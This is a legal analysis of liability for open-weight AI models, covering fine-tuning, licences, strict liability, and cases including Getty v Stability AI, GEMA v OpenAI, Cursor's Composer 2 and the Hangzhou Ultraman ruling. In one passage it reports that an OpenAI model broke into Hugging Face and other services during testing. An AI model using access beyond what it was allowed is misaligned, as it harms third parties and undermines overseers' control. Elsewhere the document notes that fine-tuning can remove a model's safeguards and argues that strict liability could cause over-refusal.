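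These rules help less with a problem specific to published weights. The claimant must prove which model the wrongdoer used, usually without the developer's logs. If several equally capable models were free to download, the developer can also argue that the wrongdoer would have used another one and caused the same injury. This defence gets stronger with every comparable release, so the first company to publish a dangerous capability runs a greater legal risk than later ones.

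### Components and alterations

When a company builds a published model into an app, the model is a component. Under the rule for component makers that the *Garcia* court applied, a claimant suing the model's developer has to show that the weights themselves were defective, because a developer that only posts weights takes no part in building them into an app.

*O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) illustrates how far tort law protects the maker of a component that isn't itself defective. California's Supreme Court refused to hold companies that supplied valves and pumps for Navy ships liable for asbestos in parts that others had made. One of its reasons was that manufacturers could hardly insure against the unknown hazards of every product that people might use with theirs. Ramakrishnan suggests that this concern may be even greater for general-purpose models, because people can build them into almost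 anything.

A developer that goes further and compares its weights to a raw material has a weak argument. According to the commentary in the *Restatement (Third)*, basic materials such as sand and kerosene cannot have a defective design, and whoever chooses an unsuitable use for them is responsible. A supplier cannot make sand safer for an unsuitable use, but a developer decides what its model learns and how it responds, and two general models can differ greatly in how safely they answer the same medical question.

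A developer can also argue in its defence that someone else altered the model. States differ on how to apply section 402A's substantial-change condition when the seller could have foreseen the change. New York is relatively favourable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker injured his hand when he reached through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer did not have to design safety features that nobody could circumvent. The case is a very favourable precedent for a developer whose safeguards a stranger has removed.

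The same court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using the grinder without its guard. New York also makes an exception for products that the manufacturer purposely built to work without the safety device. A claimant would argue that a developer comes close to this exception when its licence invites everyone to modify the model, although permitting a change is not quite the same as designing the product for it.

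In California, by contrast, a modification excuses the manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Developers know that people fine-tune published models and that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. So a developer could win in New York and lose in California over the same download. It cannot avoid the less favourable state's law, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

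Removing a model's safeguards also differs from cutting a hole in a gate, because the moulding machine was safe until the factory altered it, whereas a model that can plan a cyberattack already had that ability when the developer published it. The stranger only removed its tendency to refuse. A claimant would do well to argue that the defect is the dangerous ability itself, which no one altered. The developer would answer that the ability also makes the model useful to people who defend computer systems, and a court would then have to weigh the benefits against the risks, much as it would in a negligence case.

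### What an "as is" licence covers

Developers usually publish weights under a licence that offers the model "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for damage. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4 percent used a permissive open-source licence, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Both of these licences contain such a disclaimer.

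The disclaimer can bind only people who accept the licence. A patient who uses a pharmacy's app has never seen the licence, and neither has a factory worker injured by a hacker. Even a downloader who accepted the terms could bring a product claim for bodily injury, because under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)* on product liability, sellers cannot disclaim responsibility for harm to people.

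Disclaimers work much better against business losses. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally leave purely financial harm to contract law, and here the contract excludes the developer's liability. If a faulty model forces a pharmacy app to shut down for a month, the app's owner probably cannot recover the lost sales from the model's developer.

The licence may not form a contract. An open-source licence is essentially permission to copy a work protected by copyright. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. If they are right, a downloader might not need permission, and the developer would have to show that the downloader agreed to the terms in some other way. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to.

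The same difficulty affects policies that forbid certain uses. Only 21.2 percent of the models had one, and some developers combine a policy with a licence that permits every use. A ban on medical dosing may still help the developer in a negligence case because it warns people who modify the model. But the developer will then find it hard to claim that it never expected that use.

### Whether generosity should matter

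Open-source programmers have seldom faced tort claims. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) attributes this to strong ideological commitments, persistent licence terms and the difficulty of suing scattered, often anonymous volunteers. None of these is a legal rule that publishing for free creates immunity. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) argues that people who assume such a rule are reviving charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from suit, so that a patient injured by a charitable hospital's carelessness might get nothing. American courts and legislatures largely abandoned the doctrine during the twentieth century, reasoning that an injury is just as painful and expensive when a charity causes it.

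Donated food is the closest parallel in the earlier article. Choi writes that under the common law, giving food away instead of selling it did not change liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection to encourage donations. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith, unless they act with gross negligence or intend harm. Choi sees this history as a model for open-source code, in which liability is the default and legislators decide on any exceptions.

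The best reply is that most developers don't need a charity's immunity, because their defence rests on lack of control. A hospital treats its own patients, and people generally eat donated food as is, but a developer never meets the people its model affects, and others may have changed the model several times before it reaches those people. That is a good reason to examine causation closely, but it doesn't justify immunity for a model that was already unsafe when it was released.

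Choi also replies that the public benefits of open-source release do not outweigh the ordinary reasons for requiring due care. Choi is right that these benefits do not justify immunity, but in a negligence case they help determine what due care requires. A court could reject every special rule for open-source developers and still find most releases reasonable. The comparison with charity is also strained for Meta and OpenAI, since both publish models as part of a business.

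Nobel and colleagues point out that volunteers on small projects typically have no insurance and no money for lawyers, so even an unsuccessful suit could end a project. Large companies would survive, and the market would become more concentrated. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards but protect genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. This seems better than a general exemption for open-source releases, because it would protect a university laboratory without covering a company that gives away a model to sell computing power.

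### Liability for each part of a release

Nobel and colleagues believe that current law rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes a powerful model's weights and has no further involvement can argue that it lost control of the model and so did not cause any later harm. Publishing safety tests, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or operating records, however, gives claimants evidence to use against the developer. Releasing weights, which cannot be undone, may therefore carry less legal risk than disclosures that would help outsiders spot problems.

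One proposal, offered as a research agenda rather than a finished scheme, is for the law to treat each part of an AI system separately. Courts or legislatures could penalise the reckless distribution of high-risk components, perhaps by narrowing the defences available when people suffer physical or emotional harm. Developers would get legal protection for disclosures that let others audit and improve a system. The rules would also recognise partly open arrangements, such as letting auditors inspect a dataset that the public cannot download.

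They also suggest a "duty to inquire" for those who use open models. Before relying on a model, a company would have to check its model card (the description that accompanies the download) and any published reports of vulnerabilities, and it would have to make more effort when the stakes are higher. The draft version gives medicine as an example of a high-risk setting. Whistleblower protection would help expose dangers that a company doesn't disclose.

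The duty to inquire is attractive because the company putting a model to use knows what it is for, but the duty depends on developers publishing something useful to read. Chae and colleagues found a model card for 99.6 percent of the models they examined, and 75.2 percent had fields about safety. Many of the safety sections, however, contain only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and describe no tests or known failures. A firm that read such a card before building a dosing tool would learn almost nothing. The duty would work better if developers also had to report what they tested, and if the protection for disclosures kept those reports from being used as evidence against them.

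### Publishing weights as free speech

A developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. This differs from the argument in *Garcia*, which was about what a chatbot writes. The leading precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program when the government required an export licence for it. In 1996 a federal court in California held that source code is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, which weakens the precedent.

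Programmers can explain ideas to each other in source code. Researchers study weights, but no one can read these long lists of numbers the way programmers read code. Nobel and colleagues consider it unclear whether courts would protect weights as speech. Rozenshtein has argued elsewhere that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights, while the lawyer Michael Paradis has argued that the First Amendment rules out most regulation of large language models. Users might also claim a right to receive information through a model, whether or not the weights are protected.

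An injured person's claim could survive even if weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A worker injured in a cyberattack likewise complains about what a model can do, not about any idea its developer expressed. Bernstein was also challenging a rule that required permission before he could publish. Damages are awarded after an injury and leave the developer free to publish, though a large enough award could deter publication just as effectively. The speech defence looks stronger against a statute that bans the release of certain models than against an ordinary negligence claim.

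### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Weil gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*: a person struck by rubble from dynamite blasting and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. Both can recover damages even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. Weil thinks courts should treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main tool for governing such systems, not a stopgap until regulation arrives, because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they impose on others.

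Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also argues for strict liability, citing the 2026 incidents in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face and other services during testing. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro argues that safeguards will always be imperfect, and that strict liability would spare juries from deciphering new research to decide what reasonable care means. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. He would make the company hosting a model and its user jointly liable. This suits hosted models, but it offers little guidance on the liability of a developer that publishes the weights and doesn't host the model.

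Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* on physical and emotional harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Ramakrishnan doubts that releasing a model qualifies, partly because courts have mostly applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who supply them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for instance, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to be common soon. This argument about common usage is less convincing, because very few companies can train the most advanced models, however many people use them.

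Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it ignores benefits. A developer pays for the harm its model helps cause but receives only part of the benefit the model provides. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse far too often, and many people with sensible questions would get no help. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

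Weil replies that the government should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse risky questions. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no legislature is likely to create one.

Strict liability could instead be limited to models with a few extreme abilities, such as designing new pathogens. That would avoid most of the objection, but someone would have to decide which abilities qualify. Ramakrishnan asks where the line would fall between a model that can attack infrastructure on its own, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. He sees only differences in the degree of risk, which negligence already takes into account.

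He notes that juries do not need to understand a model's inner workings to judge whether its developer was careless. In car cases they look at the manufacturer's policies, decisions and accident rates, and they could do the same for AI developers. He has the stronger argument under existing law, at least for published weights, where most of the danger comes from what other people do. A legislature could still choose strict liability for the worst cases.

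### The published versions of the two examples

In the dosage example, the patient can sue the app company and the firm that fine-tuned the model, because both supplied their products commercially. The claim against the developer depends mostly on where the error came from. An expert can test this by comparing the original and fine-tuned models, as under the EU directive.

If the fine-tuned version recommends the dangerous dose but the original model does not, the developer supplied a sound component and the firm introduced the defect. A product claim against the developer would fail in almost any state. A negligence claim would probably fail too, for the same reason as in Ramakrishnan's university example, unless the developer had encouraged medical fine-tuning without disclosing a known problem.

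If the original model makes the same mistake, the patient has a reasonable case against its developer. A product liability claim would require a commercial release, so it might work against Meta but not against a university. In many states the patient would also have to identify a safer design the developer could have used. A negligence claim would depend on whether the developer tested the model's medical answers and what it told modifiers about them. The developer would reply that any competent firm checks its doses before selling a dosing tool. The firm's failure to check was foreseeable, so it need not break the chain of causation, but a jury could well assign most of the fault to the firm. The "as is" licence would not affect the patient's claim, although it might prevent the firm from recovering its own business losses.

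The worker in the misuse example has a harder case to make. In New York, *Robinson* would be an obstacle to a product claim based on the missing safeguards, while in California the developer could not easily argue that their removal was unforeseeable. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does cover bodily injury, but such claims have failed against gun makers because the danger came from criminal misuse, as it did here.

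Negligence is the worker's best claim, and it could depend on the developer's own test results. Suppose the tests showed that the model, without its safeguards, could break into industrial control systems and that no other free model could, but the developer published the weights anyway. The attack would then be the danger that made the release careless, so the stranger's crime would not excuse the developer. If the model was no better at hacking than a dozen others already online, the worker would struggle to prove that withholding it would have prevented the attack.

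The worker must first prove that the stranger used this model. The developer has no record of that use, so the evidence may have to come from the stranger's own computer, if the police find it. The worker also cannot argue, as in the hosted version, that the developer should have noticed the stranger's requests and closed the account, because the developer could have prevented the injury only before it published the weights.

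## Getty Images v Stability AI and responsibility for a downloadable model

Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, sued the British company Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into images. People could either download the models or use them as a hosted service. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice in London ruled on the case in November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The dispute was about intellectual property, not injury, but she had to decide who had released each version of the model and who was responsible for its output.

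People could download the weights of most versions from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers. They could also use the model on Stability's computers through the DreamStudio website or an API.

Stability accepted that the training data included at least some images from Getty's websites, but Getty dropped its claim about the training shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped a claim about copied images in the output, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The two main claims left were that the model was itself an unlawful copy that had entered Britain, and that it put imitations of Getty's trade marks on the images it generated.

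### Who released the first versions

Versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022 on the GitHub and Hugging Face pages of CompVis, a research group at a Munich university. Stability had provided the computing power and taken part in discussions about the training. Its chief executive had sought funding for "our" model, and Stability announced the launch on its website with links to the CompVis pages. Getty argued that all this made the release Stability's own.

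The judge disagreed, because CompVis controlled the pages and the licence named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners. Stability's links only told people where to find the weights. Paying for the computing didn't make Stability directly liable either, because a company that funds, commissions or even procures someone else's infringement of these rights isn't directly liable for it. Such a company can be jointly liable with the infringer, but Getty had expressly given up that argument before the trial.

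Stability was still responsible for the same early versions when people used them through its own services. From version 2.0 on, it trained the models from scratch and published the weights on its own pages, and it accepted responsibility for those releases.

The ruling seems to let companies release a model without being liable for it, by paying a university to publish the weights. Before the launch, an engineer at Hugging Face had similarly proposed giving the academic model a different name from Stability's service, in case people blamed the service for what others did with the unfiltered model. But a future claimant could argue joint liability, which Getty did not, so the ruling is a weak precedent for a company that works closely with the researchers it funds.

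### Whether the weights were an infringing copy

British copyright law covers people who deal in unlawful copies as well as those who make them. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. This would include, for example, novels printed overseas without the author's permission.

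Getty applied this rule to the weights. Training had involved storing copies of its photographs on servers, which Getty said would have been unlawful in Britain. It argued that every download in Britain therefore imported an infringing copy.

The judge rejected Stability's first defence, that an article must be a physical object. The Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she saw no reason why Parliament would have protected electronic copies on a disk but not in the cloud. Cloud storage did not exist when the Act was passed in 1988, but British courts generally interpret statutes in the light of later technology. Weights sent over the internet can therefore be an article under the Act.

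Stability's second defence succeeded. The judge held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point, even if only briefly. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a memory chip that held a copy of a video game's data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy only for that fraction of a second. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs and were the product of patterns learned from the images.

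The file sizes supported this finding. The full dataset from which the developers drew their training images takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. That file is too small to store every image, but a model can still memorise a few that recur many times during training. Both sides' experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of training images. Getty did not allege that this had happened to any of its works, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a claimant proves that a model has memorised a particular photograph.

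Getty's strongest argument was that whether section 27 covers an article depends on how the article was made, not what it contains. If the weights fall outside the section, a developer can train a model in a country with weaker copyright law and distribute it in Britain. The judge answered that the Act protects against copying, and that Parliament could not have meant it to cover an article that is not a copy.

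The High Court judge accepted that other lawyers might reasonably disagree with her. In a short ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and could affect software well beyond AI. The case was due to go before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' analysis, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

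### Why downloading and remote access differ

The judge added that if she was wrong and the weights were an infringing copy, each download, of possibly millions, would bring a copy into Britain. Stability would then be liable for distributing the later versions through Hugging Face. She found that Stability knew enough to be liable because its staff had discussed the Getty watermarks in the training data. In one internal chat, a participant predicted "a ton of noise" over the use of copyrighted images, whether or not that use turned out to be legal.

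Even then, Stability would not be liable for DreamStudio or the API. It ran both from servers outside Britain, so users there received images but the model itself was never imported. Under this part of copyright law, publishing the weights carries a risk that hosting the same model abroad avoids. In injury law, hosting usually exposes the developer to more liability than publishing does, and the server's location makes no difference to the injury a patient in Britain suffers from taking the wrong dose.

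### Who was responsible for the watermarks

Getty puts watermarks with its brand names on the preview images on its websites, including iStock. Stable Diffusion sometimes added imitations of these watermarks to new images because its training data contained so many watermarked images. To win, Getty had to show that Stability itself had used the marks in the course of trade. Stability replied that users generated the images and that it had only supplied a tool.

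Earlier European cases gave Stability some support, holding that Google does not use a trade mark when it lets advertisers buy the mark as a search keyword, and that Amazon does not use one merely by storing perfume for another seller. A defendant uses a mark only through "active behaviour and direct or indirect control" of the use. But the judge found that Stability met this test because it had trained the later models, could have filtered watermarked images out of the data, and had made the models available to the public.

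Users of Stable Diffusion choose the prompt but not what the model learned. Professor Farid, an expert witness, contrasted it with Photoshop, where the person making a picture controls every pixel. He said that a Stable Diffusion user's control ends when they push the button. Nobody wanted a watermark, since it spoils the image, so it made little sense to say that users controlled when one appeared.

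Stability had more control over its hosted services, where it could change prompts that named celebrities and block harmful images before users saw them. People who downloaded the model could alter its code or train it further. But the judge also held Stability responsible for watermarks from downloaded copies of version 2, because it had trained the weights and written the accompanying code. The licence made users "accountable for the Output", and the terms of the hosted services called them solely responsible, but neither term changed Stability's role in making the model.

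The results were much narrower than this reasoning suggests.

| Version | Download | Hosted by Stability | Trade mark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | CompVis published the weights | Yes | Infringed iStock's marks, through hosted use only |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Stability published the weights | Yes | Infringed Getty's marks |
| XL | Stability published most variants | Yes | No infringement proved |
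| 1.6 | Weights not published | Yes | No infringement proved |

For each version of Stable Diffusion, Getty had to prove that at least one ordinary user in Britain had generated a watermark. It found no evidence of this for XL or 1.6, even though people had generated an estimated 12.59 billion images with the various models by August 2023. Its best example from version 2.1 misspelled the company's name as "gettyimaiges", which was similar enough to Getty's trade mark to infringe it but not identical. The judge called her trade mark findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and refused Stability permission to appeal against them.

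Getty might have found more evidence in Stability's records. Stability held 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated, but its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not press for them, and the judge later said Getty could at least have analysed a sample. No comparable archive exists for downloaded copies. Getty's evidence from real users came largely from posts on Reddit and other sites, and from messages to the company.

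By December 2025 Stability had retired all the affected versions and given the court a formal undertaking, but neither step affects copies that people had already downloaded.

### The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics

A week after the *Getty* judgment, a German court found that a model did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. According to the law firm Peterka Partners, the Munich Regional Court treated this as evidence that the model had memorised the lyrics in its parameters. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court counted both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions.

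OpenAI could not rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. Meese reports that the court applied the exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages against two OpenAI companies. It dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

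The two courts agreed more than their results suggest. The British judge asked whether the weights had ever contained a copy, and Getty did not claim that they had. The Munich court found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained the lyrics. A British claimant with similar evidence might satisfy the *Getty* test. The courts also reached similar conclusions about users. According to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, the Munich court held that simple prompts do not shift liability for the output to the user.

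OpenAI hosted its models, but the court's reasoning would be harder on a developer that publishes weights. If a model contains a song, everyone who downloads the weights copies the song. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A hosting company could comply with that part of the order by moving its servers abroad, and it could filter lyrics out of the answers. A developer that has published its weights can't move the copies on other people's computers in Germany or filter their output.

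The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, confirmed in July 2026 that the appeal was still open. According to the same report, GEMA largely won its Munich Regional Court suit against the AI music company Suno over six songs, but that ruling is not final either.

The EU's highest court may also rule on who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court.

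### What carries over to injury claims

A court in an injury case will also have to work out who released a model, and it can use the same evidence of whose page hosted the weights, whom the licence named and who did the training. Stability's emails about "our" model did not help Getty, but under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, similar emails could help a claimant show that a sponsor had commissioned a model and so counts as its manufacturer. In a negligence case, a court could also ask whether the sponsor itself was careless, for example by promoting a model it knew was unsafe.

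The ruling that weights can be an "article" is less useful to an injured person because the judge drew that meaning from the rest of the copyright statute. British product liability law has its own definition of a product, which refers to "goods or electricity".

The judge's reasoning about control is the most useful part of the judgment, though it would not bind a court in an injury case. In the dosage example, the patient wanted a correct dose, just as Stable Diffusion's users wanted an image without a watermark. Typing the question does not make the patient responsible for what the model learned, and a term in the app saying otherwise should not change that. The reasoning suggests that the developer is responsible if the error came from the original training, and that the firm that chose the fine-tuning data is responsible if the error came from that data. But the judge did not have to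 divide responsibility between a developer and a modifier, because Getty's case did not concern fine-tuned copies.

An injury claim also requires proof of more than responsibility for an output. Getty did not have to prove that Stability had been careless or that a watermark had physically harmed anyone.

The watermark reasoning gives the worker in the misuse example little help, because the stranger wanted the model to assist with the attack. The judge distinguished unwanted watermarks from images that a user deliberately seeks. Getty had accepted that people who prompt the model for images of child sexual abuse commit the crime, and that Stability does not. The worker never typed a prompt and is not to blame for the attack, but would need a separate reason to hold the developer liable, such as the developer's carelessness in releasing a model it knew could break into factories.

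## Hosts that distribute or serve another company's weights

The liability of a company that handles another developer's model depends on what the company did with the model in the case at hand. A repository such as Hugging Face stores the files for anyone to download. Getty sued Stability AI but not Hugging Face, which hosted the weights. A cloud company loads the model onto its own servers and sells access. A product company builds an app or tool on the model and deals with the public. One company can do several of these things at once.

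### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. The launch materials presented it as Cursor's own and did not name the model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Users noticed a revealing model name in a web address, and one asked about it on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI of Beijing had released in January. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* records that Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face under a modified MIT licence, without the training code.

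In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used its Kimi model through Fireworks AI, a cloud company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then confirmed the base model and described the changes. Cursor first trained Kimi further on data that was mostly code. It then updated all the weights through reinforcement learning, which rewarded good solutions to programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor estimated that the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, eWeek reports. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base, or nine times the European Commission's threshold of one-third of the base model's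 compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, Cursor would therefore be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU. The Commission expected modifications this large to be rare.

Anysphere is also the manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules because it developed Composer 2 and sells it under its own name. Moonshot is more exposed to liability than a developer whose model a stranger downloads, because it knew the customer and had authorised the use. A claimant could therefore argue that Moonshot consented to the modification. If a court agreed, Moonshot could not escape liability by proving that the defect arose during Anysphere's training.

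Many companies have no such partnership. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies that use Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and that one version handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. Such a company has no contract that obliges the developer to reimburse it after an injury. It may also be slow to fix a defect. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months.

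### What the Kimi licences require

The K2.5 licence adds one condition to the MIT text. A company must prominently display "Kimi K2" in any product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The forum user asked why Cursor had not displayed the name. The partnership may have replaced the public licence, and Moonshot's statement contained no complaint.

This condition could make Moonshot easier to sue in Europe. Under recital 36, the directive's rule on companies that put their name on a product also covers a company that authorises someone else to add its name. A claimant could argue that Moonshot does this by requiring "Kimi K2" to appear on the screen. Moonshot would answer that the name identifies a component, like a chip maker's sticker on a laptop. Moonshot's reading seems better if the product's own brand is more prominent.

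The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is stricter for cloud companies. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes a clause for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to install corrected weights or keep logs, and so regain some of the control it gave up by publishing the weights. But the agreements would also be evidence that the release was commercial and that Moonshot had approved what a particular host did.

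### Finding a defendant inside the EU

An injured European can sue a foreign manufacturer but may struggle to collect damages if it has no assets in Europe. Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's directive therefore makes certain other parties liable.

| Party | When it is liable | Does it fit published weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | It first supplies a product from outside the EU on the EU market | Possibly, if a European company serves the model |
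| Authorised representative | It holds the foreign manufacturer's written mandate for specified tasks | Yes, if the developer has appointed one |
| Fulfilment service provider | It handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and the EU has no importer or representative | Doubtful |
| Distributor | No liable party in the EU can be identified, and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | Possibly, for a host |
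| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if consumers can contract with traders there and would reasonably think that the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product | Unlikely for a repository |

These categories fit physical goods better than downloaded files, but they leave a gap even for physical goods. *Nordic paper on e-commerce from 3. countries* (2025), by the Danish trade body Dansk Erhverv, describes how a consumer who buys from a seller outside the EU through an online marketplace is the importer, and no company in the EU is responsible for the product. Someone who downloads weights for personal use is in much the same position, except that the directive would not treat this person as an importer, because an importer has to supply the product commercially.

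A European cloud company that serves Kimi to paying customers is a better candidate for liability. It would argue that it is only a distributor, because Moonshot had already placed the model on the EU market by letting Europeans download it. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on whether each copy of a file counts as a separate product, which is unsettled. The cloud company's defence would be much weaker if Moonshot had excluded Europe from its release.

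The authorised representative would often be the easiest party for an injured person to find, because the directive's definition seems broad enough to include the representative that the AI Act requires. The Act's open-source exemption removes that requirement, so a person injured by an open model may have nobody in Europe to sue, even if a closed model from the same country would have a representative. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires large hosts to obtain separate permission, much as Llama 3.1's did. Moonshot would therefore probably need a representative in the EU if it offers K3 there.

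A court would have to stretch the definition of a fulfilment service provider to cover a repository website that makes files available worldwide. A claimant could argue that storing and sending files somewhat resembles warehousing and dispatching, but Recital 37 describes fulfilment service providers as performing many of an importer's functions.

The rule on distributors could reach beyond the host to Hugging Face. Suppose a European host serves Kimi, and Moonshot has no importer or representative in the EU. Naming Moonshot would not protect the host, but naming Hugging Face as the distributor that supplied the model would. The patient could then ask Hugging Face the same question. Hugging Face received the file from Moonshot and would have nobody else to name, so it would be liable if it counted as a distributor. It would argue that it only stores files for developers. The platform rule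 would not help the patient much either, because the download page names the developer and a free download is hard to call a purchase from a trader.

A cloud company that runs the model faces a more direct claim. Under the directive, a component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. A dosing app cannot answer users without the service that runs its model, so that service fits the definition, and the cloud company could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the customer rents bare servers and installs the weights itself, the cloud company can argue that it supplied only computing power and the defect was in the customer's software.

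### The Ultraman case in Hangzhou

Chinese courts have ruled in a case against a platform that stored and ran models its users had made. Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, which holds the copyright in the Japanese science fiction hero Ultraman, sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology in February 2024. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* names the parties, which other accounts do not.

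The dispute concerned LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models, which are small add-ons that change what a larger model produces without changing its weights. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a platform user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and trained the add-on. The user could then publish the add-on. Other users combined it with a base model and entered prompts to generate pictures that closely resembled the character.

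The platform said that it only provided a network service for models and pictures that came from others. The Hangzhou Internet Court agreed in September 2024 that it had not infringed copyright directly. But the court held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement because it should have known about the infringement and had failed to take reasonable care. Hogan Lovells lists the court's reasons:

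- The platform adapted open-source models for particular uses and earned money from memberships, so it should have understood what people were making.
- Ultraman is famous, and the platform displayed the infringing material among its homepage recommendations.
- The add-on reproduced the character reliably, whereas the output of an ordinary image model is harder to predict.
- The platform rewarded users for publishing models.
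- Its terms said that it would not review uploads, and it had no prominent way to complain.

The platform started blocking infringing content and reviewing uploads only after the suit began. The court treated this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier.

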